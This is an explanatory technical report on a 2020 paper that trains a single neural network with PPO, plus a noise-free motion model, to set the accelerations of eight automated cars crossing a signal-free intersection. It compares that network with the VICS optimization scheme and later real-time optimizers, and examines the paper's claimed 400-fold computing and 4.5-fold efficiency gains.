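# Reinforcement learning for automated cars at intersections without traffic lights: the 2020 paper by Yang Guan, Shengbo Eben Li and colleagues

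## Coordinating cars without traffic lights: the problem as it stood in 2019

*Centralized Cooperation for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Intersections* (Guan, Ren and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to bring self-driving cars through an intersection without traffic lights. A single neural network receives the positions and speeds of eight cars and sets each car's acceleration. The network learns to do this in a simulator by trial and error, a technique called reinforcement learning (RL).

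Yang Guan, Yangang Ren, Shengbo Eben Li, Qi Sun, Laiquan Luo and Keqiang Li posted the paper as a preprint on 18 December 2019. *IEEE Transactions on Vehicular Technology* published it in November 2020, and a revised preprint followed in March 2021. According to the abstract, the method needs 1/400 of the computing time of an older, optimization-based method and makes the intersection 4.5 times more efficient.

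Shengbo Eben Li, the corresponding author, received his doctorate in vehicle engineering from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2009 and became a full professor there in 2020, according to his Tsinghua staff page, *Shengbo Eben LI*. His biography in Mu, Li and colleagues (2020), *Mixed Reinforcement Learning with Additive Stochastic Uncertainty*, lists him as the leader of Tsinghua's Intelligent Driving Lab (iDLab), which describes its field as control and artificial intelligence for automated cars. A joint Tsinghua-Toyota research centre helped fund the intersection paper.

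### Why crossing paths are hard

Connected and automated vehicles are cars that drive themselves and exchange their positions and speeds with other cars or with roadside equipment. On a highway, they can form a platoon, a line in which each car follows the one ahead. Coordinating a platoon is fairly easy because the order of the cars is fixed, they all move in the same direction at about the same speed, and each car mainly has to keep the right following distance.

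Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, point out that a car approaching an intersection can act optimally and still be unable to avoid a collision. They report that between 25% and 45% of all vehicle collisions happen at intersections, although intersections make up a very small part of the road network. These collisions also tend to involve cars travelling in different directions, so the injuries are often worse.

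Guan and colleagues sort the ways in which two cars can get in each other's way into three kinds:

- *Crossing*: the two paths intersect at a point and then separate again, as when one car drives north and another drives east.
- *Converging*: the cars come from different roads and leave by the same lane, so that they need a safe gap from the merging point onwards.
- *Diverging*: the cars arrive in the same lane and leave by different ones. The danger here is a rear-end collision, for instance when the front car slows down to turn.

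In a platoon, only the gap to the next car matters. At an intersection, a car may have a crossing conflict with one car, a converging conflict with another and a diverging conflict with the car behind it, all within a few seconds. Braking for the first car may put it in the path of the second.

Coordinating the cars also means choosing the order in which they cross. If the paths of eight cars all conflicted with one another, the cars could pass in 40,320 different orders, each with infinitely many possible choices of speeds. Real layouts leave fewer orders to consider, because many pairs of paths never meet. Even so, *Real-time Cooperative Vehicle Coordination at Unsignalized Road Intersections* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a paper from a separate group, classifies its general version of the problem as NP-hard. This means that no known algorithm solves every case exactly without the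 computing time growing extremely fast as cars are added.

A traffic light avoids this problem by letting traffic from some directions through and stopping the rest. This is safe when drivers obey the light, but it wastes time. Dresner and Stone give the example of an automated car waiting at a red light in the middle of the night with no other vehicle nearby.

### Who decides: the cars or the intersection

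Cars that can communicate do not need a traffic light, but they do need another way to coordinate. In *distributed* coordination, each car works out its own movement from information sent by the other cars. In *centralized* coordination, one controller monitors all the cars near the intersection and determines how each of them moves. In the usual centralized arrangement, as Luo and colleagues describe it, a roadside computer collects every car's position, speed, acceleration, heading and intended turn by radio, computes instructions for all the cars and sends these back.

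Dresner and Stone's reservation system is an early example that falls somewhere between the two. They compare it to booking a hotel room. A program in each car, the driver agent, sends an intersection manager the car's expected arrival time and speed, its size, and how hard it can brake and accelerate. The manager divides the intersection into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's passage across them. If the car would need a tile at a moment when another car has booked it, the manager rejects the request, and the car slows down while the driver agent sends another. Otherwise the manager books the tiles and sends a confirmation. No car may enter without a confirmation, so a lost message causes a delay rather than a crash.

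So a central manager gives permission, but the cars drive themselves. Dresner and Stone chose this design deliberately, arguing that full central control would be more vulnerable to a single failure, would require "massive amounts of computational power", and would take control away from cars that are capable of driving themselves. Their manager needs little computation because it simulates at most two trajectories for each request, one in which the car accelerates as quickly as it can and one in which it holds its speed.

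However, the manager does not optimize anything. It handles requests in the order they arrive, so a car that sends its request a moment earlier can block several others that could have passed together. A controller that considered all the cars at once, and could adjust all their speeds, might find a better arrangement. This approach required the heavy computation that Dresner and Stone had warned of, and many of the researchers who pursued it used a standard method from control engineering.

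### Model predictive control and the VICS scheme

Model predictive control (MPC) works by planning repeatedly over a short future. At each time step the controller

1. reads the current positions and speeds of the cars;
2. uses a motion model to predict where the cars would go under different sequences of accelerations;
3. searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost over the next few steps;
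4. applies only the first acceleration in that sequence, throws the rest away, and starts again at the next step.

Discarding most of the plan makes the method robust, because predictions drift away from reality and a controller that plans afresh from new measurements corrects the drift before it grows. The method's weak spot is the search in the third step. With eight cars and a plan of, say, ten time steps, the controller has to choose 80 accelerations together, and do so again at every time step.

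The relevant MPC method is the vehicle-intersection coordination scheme (VICS), which Kamal, Imura and colleagues introduced in *A Vehicle-Intersection Coordination Scheme for Smooth Flows of Traffic* (2015). The paper's record lists Toyota Central R&D Labs as the institution, so Toyota is connected to both this method and the newer one. Earlier optimization schemes often reserved the whole intersection for one conflicting car at a time. VICS instead considers each pair of conflicting cars and the point where their paths meet, called the *cross-collision point*. It allows both cars inside the intersection together as long as they do not approach that point at the same time. In simulations of an intersection with turning traffic, Kamal and colleagues found that VICS performed significantly better than traffic signals.

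To express "at the same time" as a number, VICS uses a risk function. For two cars at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from their cross-collision point, the risk is

$$R = H \cdot \exp\left(-(a\,d_1^2 + a\,d_2^2)\right)$$

where $H$ is the highest possible risk, which occurs when both cars are exactly at the point, and $a$ determines how quickly the risk falls with distance. Because the two squared distances add up in the exponent, the risk is small whenever *either* car is far away. Speed does not appear in the formula at all.

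The controller then minimizes a sum over all cars and all steps of the plan. In outline, with $v_i$ for the speed of car $i$, $v_d$ for the desired speed and $u_i$ for the acceleration, the cost of one step is

$$\sum_i \left[ w_v (v_i - v_d)^2 + w_u u_i^2 \right] + \sum_{\text{pairs}} R$$

The first term penalizes departures from the desired speed, the second penalizes hard braking and accelerating, and the third sums the risk over all conflicting pairs. The weights $w_v$ and $w_u$ determine how much the first two terms count.

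Guan and colleagues give $H = 1000$ and $a = 0.005$. With these values, the risk is about 18 when two cars are each 20 m from their crossing point, about 368 when they are each 10 m away, and about 779 at 5 m. By comparison, if the desired speed is 8 m/s (about 29 km/h) and the weight is 1, a stopped car adds $8^2 = 64$ to the cost at every step, however long it has already waited.

It helps to follow one encounter through. Suppose that two cars are both 20 m from the crossing point and that a step lasts half a second, so that a car at 8 m/s covers 4 m per step. Either both drive on, or the second car stands still at 20 m and lets the first one pass. (A real car cannot stop on the spot, and the calculation ignores the cost of braking.)

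| First car's distance from the point | Risk if both drive on | Risk if the second car waits at 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 18 | 18 |
| 16 m | 77 | 38 |
| 12 m | 237 | 66 |
| 8 m | 527 | 98 |
| 4 m | 852 | 125 |
| 0 m | 1000 | 135 |
| Sum | about 2712 | about 480 |

Waiting for six steps adds 6 × 64 = 384 in lost speed, which brings the second option to about 864. That is still less than a third of the total for driving on, as it should be lower when driving on ends in a crash. More importantly, the formula gives a high risk even when no crash is near. If the second car waited at 10 m instead of 20 m, it would be well clear of the other car's path, yet the risk would still reach about 607 when the first car passed the point. If the second car instead followed through 15 m behind, nearly two seconds later at 8 m/s, the risk at that same moment would be about 325, or five times the penalty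 for a step at standstill.

With these settings, VICS tends to make cars wait well back from the intersection. More traffic strengthens this tendency, because eight cars contribute eight speed terms but can form up to 28 pairs, each with a risk term. The short horizon strengthens it too, since MPC counts only the delay within it and adds no penalty for a car that is still waiting afterwards. The optimizer will often slow a car early so that it arrives late, rather than stop it completely. But the balance between speed and caution depends on $H$, $a$ and the weights. Other values would make cars wait more or less, which matters for any comparison in which VICS is slower.

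### The computing time, and the case for learning

Guan and colleagues took up a different problem, which is that VICS takes too long to compute a plan. Luo and colleagues cite Kamal's own paper for an average computing time of about 1.76 seconds per iteration, and call this impractical in real-world use. A car at 8 m/s travels 14 m in that time, so the plan is out of date when it arrives. Two cars that were 20 m from their crossing point when the controller began its search are now 6 m from it, and the risk between them has risen from 18 to about 700.

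This was true of one scheme from 2015, not of optimization in general. Zanon, Hult and colleagues (2017), in *A Feasibility-Enforcing Primal-Decomposition SQP Algorithm for Optimal Vehicle Coordination*, had already tested an optimization-based coordinator with real cars on a test track, and reported that it ran in real time. They split up the problem so that one central solver did not have to do all the work. Still, the worry behind the 2020 paper was reasonable, because a controller that searches for the best joint plan at every step has more to search through with each additional car.

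RL offers a way to do the heavy computation beforehand. It learns a *policy*, a rule that turns the current situation into an action. Here the situation consists of the cars' positions and speeds, the action is a set of accelerations, and the rule is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training happens in a simulator, roughly as follows. The simulator puts the cars at their starting positions. At each time step the policy outputs accelerations, the simulator moves the cars, and the program computes a *reward*, a number that is high when things go well and low when they go badly, for instance when two cars crash. An *episode* is one run from the starting positions until all the cars have passed or two of them have collided, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*. The learning algorithm then changes the network's numbers a little to make actions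 that led to higher returns more likely. After many episodes the policy should collect much more reward than at the start.

The designer specifies only the reward, and the network has to learn by trial and error which car should go first. The reward plays the same role here as the cost function in VICS, and a badly balanced reward can produce a policy that is too cautious or too risky, just as badly chosen weights in the cost function can.

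MPC searches while the cars are approaching, whereas RL searches beforehand, during training. Once trained, the policy computes the accelerations from the cars' positions and speeds in a single pass through the network, which takes a fixed amount of arithmetic. Luo and colleagues, who later trained their own coordinator with another RL algorithm, report computing times of milliseconds.

In exchange, the designer gives up some flexibility, because changing how a policy behaves requires new training, whereas changing a weight in VICS takes effect at the next step. Training is also slow. Mu and colleagues, from Li's lab, note that RL methods often need massive amounts of exploration data and that those which learn from data alone tend to converge slowly. Intersections make this worse because an untrained policy often crashes cars within a few steps, which ends the episode and leaves the algorithm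 little to learn from. The simple physics of a moving car is already known, and a learning algorithm that could use it would not have to learn everything by trial and error.

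## The method: one neural network that drives eight cars

In the first version of the paper, *Centralized Conflict-free Cooperation for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Intersections*, Guan, Ren and colleagues (2019) added a simple motion model to an existing RL algorithm to speed up its training. Before training, they had to turn the intersection into a learning problem by deciding which numbers the network receives, what it controls and what earns a reward.

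### Eight cars, sixteen inputs, eight outputs

The intersection has four roads, each with one lane in and one lane out. A car can turn right, go straight or turn left from each road, which makes twelve possible movements. The experiment uses eight of them: four right turns, two straight crossings and two left turns. The paper calls the roads up, down, left and right, but this report uses compass names. The cars are as follows.

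| Comes from | Right-turning car | Other car |
|---|---|---|
| South | leaves east | turns left, leaves west |
| East | leaves north | goes straight, leaves west |
| West | leaves south | turns left, leaves north |
| North | leaves west | goes straight, leaves south |

The 2019 version mistakenly lists the car from west to north as going straight. Tracing the eight cars' paths shows that 14 of the 28 possible pairs conflict: five cross, five converge and four diverge. The western exit is the busiest, with three cars leaving by it. The cars start each episode at random positions, and the order of the two cars on each road also varies.

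Every car follows a fixed path, so one number can locate it without map coordinates. That number is the car's distance $d$ from the middle of its path, which is positive while the car approaches and negative once it is past. With its speed $v$, each car needs two numbers, or 16 in all, instead of the 24 needed with map coordinates and speed. Guan's summary of the project, *Driving AI*, calls this a state "with minimal length". The network outputs eight accelerations, one for each car, and does not steer.

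The simulator then moves the cars. In outline, with $u$ for the acceleration and $\Delta t$ for the length of a time step, which is a tenth of a second,

$$d_{t+1} = d_t - v_t\,\Delta t + \xi_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + u_t\,\Delta t$$

A car driving at 8 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² comes 0.8 m closer in one step and slows to 7.8 m/s. The term $\xi_t$ is random Gaussian noise that affects only the position. The noise grows with the car's speed, so a fast car is harder to predict than a slow one. The coefficient $c_1$ sets how strong the noise is.

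The reward has four parts:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Two cars collide (the episode ends) | −50 |
| Each time step | −1 |
| A car passes the intersection | +10 |
| All cars have passed (the episode ends) | +50 |

If all eight cars get through in $N$ steps, the return is $8 \times 10 + 50 - N = 130 - N$. A crossing that takes 80 steps, or eight seconds, has a return of 50. If two cars crash at step 20 after one car has passed, the return is $10 - 50 - 20 = -60$.

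This reward is much simpler than the VICS cost function and, unlike it, doesn't penalise hard braking or near misses. Two cars that clear each other by a centimetre get the same reward as two that stay ten metres apart, whereas the VICS risk term rises long before any contact. The reward therefore favours tight crossings. The collision penalty discourages crashes but, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't rule them out.

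### How PPO improves a policy

The learning algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO uses two networks here. The *actor* is the policy, and it outputs an average acceleration and a standard deviation for each car. During training, the program draws the actual acceleration at random from that distribution, so that the cars sometimes do something new. The *critic* estimates the value $V(s)$ of a situation $s$, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with each reward multiplied by $\gamma = 0.99$ for every step of delay. The bonus of 50 for clearing the intersection is therefore worth about 22 when it is 80 steps ahead.

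PPO runs the current policy for a while, records what happened, and then works out for each step whether the chosen accelerations turned out better or worse than the critic expected. The difference at a single step is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward. Suppose the critic puts the present situation at 30. The cars move, the step costs 1, and the critic puts the new situation at 34. Then $\delta_t = -1 + 0.99 \times 34 - 30 = 2.66$, so things went better than expected. The benefit of braking may show only a second later, when another car has gone through the gap. PPO therefore adds up the differences of the following steps too, each with about 94% of the weight of the one before ($0.99 \times 0.95$), so that the weight halves after about 11 steps. The total is the *advantage* $A$ of the action.

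An action with a positive advantage should become more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. The *probability ratio* measures how far an update has gone:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. A ratio of 1.5 means the updated policy makes the action 1.5 times as likely as before.

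The obvious approach is to change the network so that $\rho A$ becomes as large as possible. This goes wrong because the advantage comes from a limited number of noisy samples, and nothing stops the algorithm from raising the ratio to 5 or 10 on the strength of one lucky crossing. PPO instead maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A\big)$$

averaged over the samples. The clip function replaces any ratio above 1.2 by 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 by 0.8. With an advantage of 2 and a ratio of 1.5, the plain product is 3 and the clipped one is $1.2 \times 2 = 2.4$. PPO takes the smaller, 2.4, and a further rise in the ratio would add nothing.

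| Advantage | Ratio | Plain product | Clipped product | PPO uses | Effect of this sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | no push to raise the probability further |
| +2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | still pushes the probability up |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3 | −2.4 | −3 | still pushes the probability down |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.6 | −1.6 | no push to lower it further |

The two middle rows show why PPO takes a minimum instead of only clipping. In both, the update has moved the policy in the wrong direction, and the sample keeps its full weight until the policy has moved back.

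Clipping greatly improved results when Schulman and colleagues compared several versions on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without any limit, the average score was −0.39, mostly because of one task that went very badly. Clipping at 0.2, the value Guan and colleagues adopted, raised the average to 0.82, compared with 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3.

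At the intersection, one "action" is the set of all eight cars' accelerations. They share a single advantage, so when two cars crash, another car's sensible braking is penalised too, and only averaging over many samples can show which car was at fault. The ratio also covers all eight accelerations. Because the actor draws each one separately, the ratio is the product of eight smaller ratios, and it reaches the limit of 1.2 if each of these rises by just 2.3%. PPO can therefore change each car's behaviour only slightly before the limit takes effect.

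### What the motion model adds

PPO's main weakness is that it needs a lot of data. It can learn only from samples that the current policy has produced, so it discards them after each round of updates. Guan and colleagues considered reusing old samples but rejected the idea because an older policy chose different accelerations and brought the cars into different situations. Correcting for the second difference would require knowing how often each policy reaches each situation, which is hard to estimate.

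Their alternative, model accelerated PPO (MA-PPO), produces extra samples by calculation. The model is the pair of motion equations above without the noise term. One iteration of training goes like this:

1. The current policy drives the cars in the noisy simulator, which yields the *real samples*. (They are real only in the sense that they come from the simulator.)
2. PPO updates the actor and the critic with them.
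3. Starting from real samples, the motion model calculates what would happen if the updated policy drove on for a fixed number of steps, the *rollout depth* $D$. The same reward table applies. These are the *virtual samples*.
4. PPO updates both networks again, this time with the virtual samples.

The next iteration starts with fresh real samples.

The fixed depth follows an idea in *Model-Based Value Expansion for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Feinberg, Wan and colleagues, 2018), which Guan's group cites. A model's prediction gets worse the further ahead it runs, so it makes sense to stop while it is still accurate. Feinberg and colleagues used the predicted steps only to give the critic better values to learn from, and warned that feeding model data straight into the learning algorithm can lead to poor results. MA-PPO does feed model data in directly, but its model is a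 formula that its designers knew to be correct on average, whereas Feinberg's group used a neural network that had to learn the physics from data.

More recent work shows how much this difference matters. In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) examined a widely used algorithm that trains on samples from a learned model. In seven of fifteen tasks from one benchmark suite, it did no better than an untrained policy, even when the model predicted only one step ahead. They traced the failures to how the algorithm trained its model, whose predicted rewards collapsed towards zero in one of the tasks. After they made two changes to that training, the algorithm outperformed its model-free counterpart in five of the seven tasks. MA-PPO avoids these particular faults because its model is a formula that needs no training and its rewards come straight from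 the table.

### Training, and the twofold speed-up

The actor and critic each have two hidden layers of 128 units. The actor has about 21,000 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by present standards. Sixteen parallel workers, each with its own copy of the simulator, each collect 2,048 steps per iteration, for a total of 32,768. Each worker goes through its batch ten times in portions of 64, and the program averages the changes the workers compute before applying them. A full training run takes 50 million steps, or about 58 days of simulated driving. Guan and colleagues trained both PPO and MA-PPO with five random seeds, giving five runs of each that differ only in their random numbers.

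In the 2019 version, the average episode length first rises steeply and then falls. At the start, most episodes end early in a crash. Around the 20th iteration, for example, the car going straight from the east and the one from the north collided with hardly any change of speed, while one of the others was already braking. The policy then learns to avoid the large penalty for crashing by letting cars whose paths don't cross go first while the rest wait, which makes episodes long. After that, the penalty of −1 per step gradually reduces needless waiting. In an episode from the end of training, the car from the north, which had started furthest from the centre, slowed down for about 26 steps while others passed, and then accelerated through.

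Both algorithms end up at a return of about 50. MA-PPO gets there after around 500 iterations and PPO after nearly 1,000, so Guan and colleagues report that the model doubles the speed of learning. MA-PPO needs roughly 16 million real samples, or 19 days of simulated driving, while PPO needs roughly 33 million, or 38 days.

But an iteration of MA-PPO contains more work than an iteration of PPO. The comparison counts the real samples and leaves out the virtual ones, and it also leaves out the second round of updates. PPO makes 320 updates per iteration (32 portions, ten times over). If the virtual batch is as large as the real one, MA-PPO makes 640. At the point of convergence the totals are then

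$$500 \times 640 = 320{,}000 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1{,}000 \times 320 = 320{,}000$$

The two algorithms would have needed the same number of updates and, counting virtual samples, the same amount of data. This follows from the paper's settings, though Guan and colleagues do not make the calculation and might dispute the conclusion. A virtual sample is almost the same as a real one because the motion model is the simulator without its noise. On this reading, MA-PPO learned about as much from each sample as PPO did, but processed twice as many per iteration.

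*When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) argues that training on a learned model's predictions is one way of applying more computation to the same experience, and that other ways may work just as well. The paper tests this against a method that had learned Atari games from little play by training on such predictions. That method's developers had compared it with one that stores past steps and trains on them again. When van Hasselt and colleagues let this second method make more updates per step of play, it matched the model-based method's performance after 70,000 steps instead of about 100,000. It also needed about a fifth as many extra samples (3.2 million stored steps instead of 15.2 million predicted ones).

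The equivalent test at the intersection would be to let PPO go through each batch twenty times instead of ten, so that it makes as many updates per real step as MA-PPO. If PPO still needed 33 million steps, the motion model would explain why MA-PPO needs fewer. This may well be the case, because the motion model can calculate the outcome of accelerations that have only just become likely under the updated policy, whereas stored samples only record what has already happened. PPO in particular cannot make much use of old samples.

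Guan and colleagues justify the model by saying that the simulator takes too much time. Halving the number of simulator steps would save considerable time with a slow, detailed traffic simulator, but little with one that consists of two short equations and a random number. The number of iterations is also not a measure of how many hours of computing either algorithm took.

### When the model is wrong

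In the 2020 version of the paper, Guan and colleagues tested how accurate the model has to be. They ran the simulator at four increasing noise levels, with $c_1$ at 1/60, 1/30, 1/15 and 1/6, but did not change the motion model, so the model became less accurate as the noise increased. At each level they trained MA-PPO with rollout depths of 5, 15, 30 and 50 steps (half a second to five seconds), and PPO for comparison. Each trained policy drove 15 episodes.

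More noise lowered the return of every policy, including those trained with plain PPO. The cars became more cautious and took longer to cross. MA-PPO did about as well as PPO at the two lower noise levels, whatever the rollout depth, but it did worse at the two higher levels, where its results declined further as the rollouts got deeper.

A rough calculation suggests why. Independent errors partly cancel, so after $D$ steps at constant speed the error in a car's calculated position is typically $\sqrt{D}$ times the error of one step, or about 2.2 times after 5 steps and 7 times after 50. If the noise is weak, the error is still small after 50 steps, but if the noise is strong, two cars that are a safe distance apart in the virtual sample often collide in the simulator, and PPO then rewards the actions that lead to the collision. Guan and colleagues give a similar explanation, based on errors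 in the critic's values and in the updates, and advise choosing the depth according to how accurate the model is.

Fifteen episodes per policy is a small sample, and with only one policy trained for each setting, some of the differences may be due to chance in training. But the steady decline with depth is hard to attribute to chance, and it fits what Feinberg's group had found about long predictions. The experiment tests only one kind of error. The noise averages out to zero, so the model's predicted positions are correct on average even at the highest noise level. A model that overestimated the brakes would be wrong in the same direction at every step, and its error would grow much faster than $\sqrt{D}$.

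### What the formulation leaves out

The task's setup limits the method in several ways. Each episode begins with eight cars and ends when they have left, with no new traffic arriving, so the policy learns to clear one group as fast as possible. This may not keep a busy intersection flowing, because a quick crossing for these eight cars might hold up the next eight. All the cars are automated and carry out the requested acceleration exactly, and there are no human drivers, cyclists or pedestrians. The controller receives positions and speeds without delay, but if a message were a tenth of a second late, a car at 10 m/s would already have moved a metre. The highest speed in the simulation is 10 m/s (36 km/h), so the policy was not trained for faster roads. The cars also follow their paths exactly, because the model leaves out steering. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this as a shortcoming,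 since steering and acceleration affect each other in a real car, and a model without steering cannot guarantee that the car stays stable.

The network is also limited to these eight movements. Its first two inputs always belong to the car turning right from the south, the next two to the car turning left from the south, and so on. It has no inputs for a ninth car or for a car going straight from the south. A different mix of cars requires training a new network.

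Duan, Yu and colleagues (2021), from Li's own group, cite the intersection paper and its 16 variables in *Fixed-Dimensional and Permutation Invariant State Representation of Autonomous Driving* as an example of a design that works only for a fixed number of vehicles in a set order. When there are too few cars, the program can fill the empty places with imaginary ones far away. When there are too many, it has to leave some out, which is hardly acceptable at an intersection. Duan, Yu and colleagues instead use the same small network to turn the data for each surrounding car into a list of numbers, then add up the lists. The sum has the same length regardless of the number of cars, and their order doesn't affect it. In their tests, this reduced the error of the learned policies by 62.2% compared with a fixed order. They designed the method for a single car that observes its surroundings, so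 a controller for all the cars would need a further step to get a separate acceleration for each car from the sum.

Later systems have also addressed some of the other omissions. *Self-learned Intelligence for Integrated Decision and Control of Automated Vehicles* (2021) applies the same kind of sum to changing numbers of cars, bicycles and pedestrians at intersections with traffic lights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a roadside controller for intersections without them in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections*. The controller handles varying numbers of cars and shows some ability to work on other maps, though their main results are for three cars at a time.

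The 2020 policy has driven cars at only one intersection. In *Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi, Moosavi and Ebrahimi (2024) call this the paper's limitation. They write that four roads with one lane each are a common layout, but real intersections vary widely in shape and traffic.

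## The 2020 comparison: how much faster, and than what

The 2019 preprint compared MA-PPO only with PPO, another way of training the network, so it could not show whether a trained network coordinates cars better than an optimizer does. For the journal version, Guan and colleagues added a test against VICS, the MPC scheme from 2015. Both main figures in the abstract come from this test.

### Ten episodes on a laptop

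Guan's group ran each method for ten episodes on a laptop processor, an Intel i9-8950HK. VICS planned 20 time steps ahead, so with eight cars it had to choose 160 accelerations at every decision. The group searched for them with SLSQP (sequential least squares programming), a general-purpose optimization routine from SciPy, a scientific software library for Python.

| | Neural network | VICS | Ratio |
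|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps to cross | 53.44 | 241.0 | 4.5 |
| The same in seconds | 5.3 | 24.1 | 4.5 |
| Average computing time per decision | 0.00417 s | 1.6456 s | about 395 |

A new decision is due every 0.1 s. The network needs about 4% of that time, while VICS needs more than 16 times the available 0.1 s. VICS took up to 30 seconds, in which a car at 8 m/s covers 240 m.

VICS could not have driven these cars on a road, because its 241 decisions per episode take nearly 400 seconds to compute and cover only 24 seconds of driving. The simulator must have held the cars still while the solver worked. VICS would achieve the 24.1 seconds if its plans arrived instantly, so the factor of 4.5 compares the plans without counting the time needed to compute them.

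The average of 53.44 cannot come from ten whole numbers, because their sum would have to be 534.4. It may be an average over the 80 cars in ten episodes, which would make it the average time per car, not the time until the last one had left. The ratio still holds if Guan's group averaged both methods in the same way.

Guan, Li and colleagues also show a typical episode for each method. The network slows cars whose paths conflict so that they reach the crossing point at different times, while VICS brings such cars to a halt. Stopping loses time even when the wait is short. A car that accelerates from rest at 2 m/s² needs four seconds to get back to 8 m/s and covers 16 m in that time, half the distance it would cover at a steady 8 m/s.

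### Where the factor of 400 comes from

The network does have a speed advantage at run time, because its search took place during training. Its computing time also hardly varies, whereas VICS needs more attempts in some situations than in others, so its worst case takes much longer than its average. A controller that must respond every tenth of a second may benefit more from a predictable computing time than from a low average.

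But the size of the advantage depends on the solver. SLSQP doesn't use the structure of the problem, such as the fact that many pairs of cars never meet. The time for each round of its search grows roughly with the cube of the number of unknowns, so planning twice as far ahead makes each round take about eight times as long. SLSQP also needs the derivative of the objective function with respect to each acceleration. Unless the programmer supplies formulas for these derivatives, SciPy estimates them by changing one acceleration at a time, which here would mean 160 extra evaluations of the whole objective function in every round.

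The 1.65 seconds in the test by Guan's group is close to the 1.76 seconds that Kamal's group had reported for its own version of VICS, so the test did not put VICS at an unfair disadvantage in this respect. It does not show what VICS could have gained from a faster solver.

The network's computing time depends just as much on software. Each of its roughly 20,500 weights takes one multiplication and one addition, so a decision needs about 41,000 operations. The network takes 4.17 milliseconds (ms) to do them, a rate of about 10 million operations per second on a processor that can do billions. Most of that time must be overhead, such as calling the neural-network library. In *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of a one-tenth-scale car, a policy with leaner code needed 30,466 operations and took 0.206 ms on a small onboard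 computer. If the intersection network ran that fast, it would be about 8,000 times as fast as VICS.

The same study's MPC controller took 13.2 ms, 64 times as long as the policy. In *Safe Overtaking for Autonomous Racing Using Hierarchical Optimization and Learning-Based Control* (2026), an MPC controller takes 1.6 ms per iteration, about twice as long as the neural network that works alongside it. Both systems control a single car, which is a far smaller problem than coordinating eight. Still, ratios of 2, 64 and 395 suggest that a figure like 1/400 applies to the two programs compared and is weak evidence about learning and optimization in general.

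### Optimizers that keep up

Guan and colleagues knew of a faster optimizer but did not test it. They cite *Quality-of-Experience-Oriented Autonomous Intersection Control in Vehicular Networks* by Dai, Liu and colleagues (2016), which turns the coordination of cars at an intersection into a *convex* problem. In the preprint, Guan's group counted this among the methods that need too much computing, but in the journal version they write that it can be "solved efficiently in real time".

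In a convex problem, the function to be minimized is shaped like a bowl, so a solver that keeps going downhill is sure to reach the best solution, and specialized solvers do this very quickly. The function VICS minimizes is not convex. For two cars on crossing paths, it has a hump where both reach the crossing point together and a valley on either side, one for each order of passing. SLSQP goes down into a valley near its starting point and can settle on a poor order. A better solver might therefore have shortened VICS's crossing times as well as its computing times.

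Convex formulations usually leave out the choice of crossing order, because an either-or choice is not convex. Zanon and colleagues, whose optimizer coordinated real cars in 2017, left finding the best order to future work. Dai and colleagues do report an optimal solution "with low overhead" for their own formulation, which accounts for passengers' comfort and long delays to individual cars. It is unknown whether their solution would have matched the network's 5.3 seconds.

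Later comparisons have partly supported the case for learning. Luo and colleagues ran their own RL coordinator and two optimizers on the same processors, with four cars turning left. The network's computation took 2 to 3 ms. An optimizer that lets conflicting cars into the middle of the intersection only one at a time took between 1 and 10 seconds, and one that searches space and time for the best trajectories took minutes. The network's crossing times were almost the same as those of the slow search when the cars started more than 20 m away, and slightly longer when they started closer. This is better evidence for a learned coordinator than the comparison with VICS, which shows only that VICS's plans could be improved. Luo's group could treat the slow search as a lower bound on the crossing time, so their results show that the network came close to the best available plan.

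Optimizers have since become much faster. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Real-Time Coordination of CAVs*, used settings close to those of the 2020 test: a 20-step horizon, steps of a tenth of a second and a top speed of 10 m/s. When one central program solved the whole problem for eight cars, it took 872 ms on a desktop computer. They then split the problem so that

1. each car plans its own trajectory, taking the others' latest plans as given;
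2. the cars exchange their plans and adjust them over a few rounds;
3. each car considers only the five or fewer others that matter most to it.

This cut the average to 64 ms for eight cars and 86 ms for twenty, both within the 0.1 s step. Each search also starts from the previous solution, which is usually still nearly right a tenth of a second later. In about 80% of cases, a single iteration was enough. On four small robots making left turns, the average was 73 ms and the worst case 95 ms. In a harder test with an unexpected obstacle, the worst case slightly exceeded 0.1 s, and the robots kept to their previous plan until the new one was ready.

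The 64 ms is about 15 times as long as the network's 4.17 ms. The times come from different computers, and Bai's method spreads the work over several. It also does more, because it plans the steering and allows for errors in position and movement. Without the allowance for errors, its computing time for twenty cars fell from 86 to 35 ms, but its collision rate rose from 4.5% to 8%.

A different formulation can make the problem smaller. Le and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Accelerating Time-Optimal Trajectory Planning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe each car's whole trajectory with one unknown, the time it leaves the intersection. Eight cars then have 8 unknowns instead of 160. The planner takes the cars one by one, tries the earliest possible exit time, checks it for conflicts and moves to slightly later times until it finds one that works. Le and Malikopoulos trained a neural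 network to predict the exit times so that the search can start close to the answer. This roughly halved the computing time and left the travel times about the same. They do not let the network control the cars directly because its predictions may break the safety rules. The search checks the predictions against those rules.

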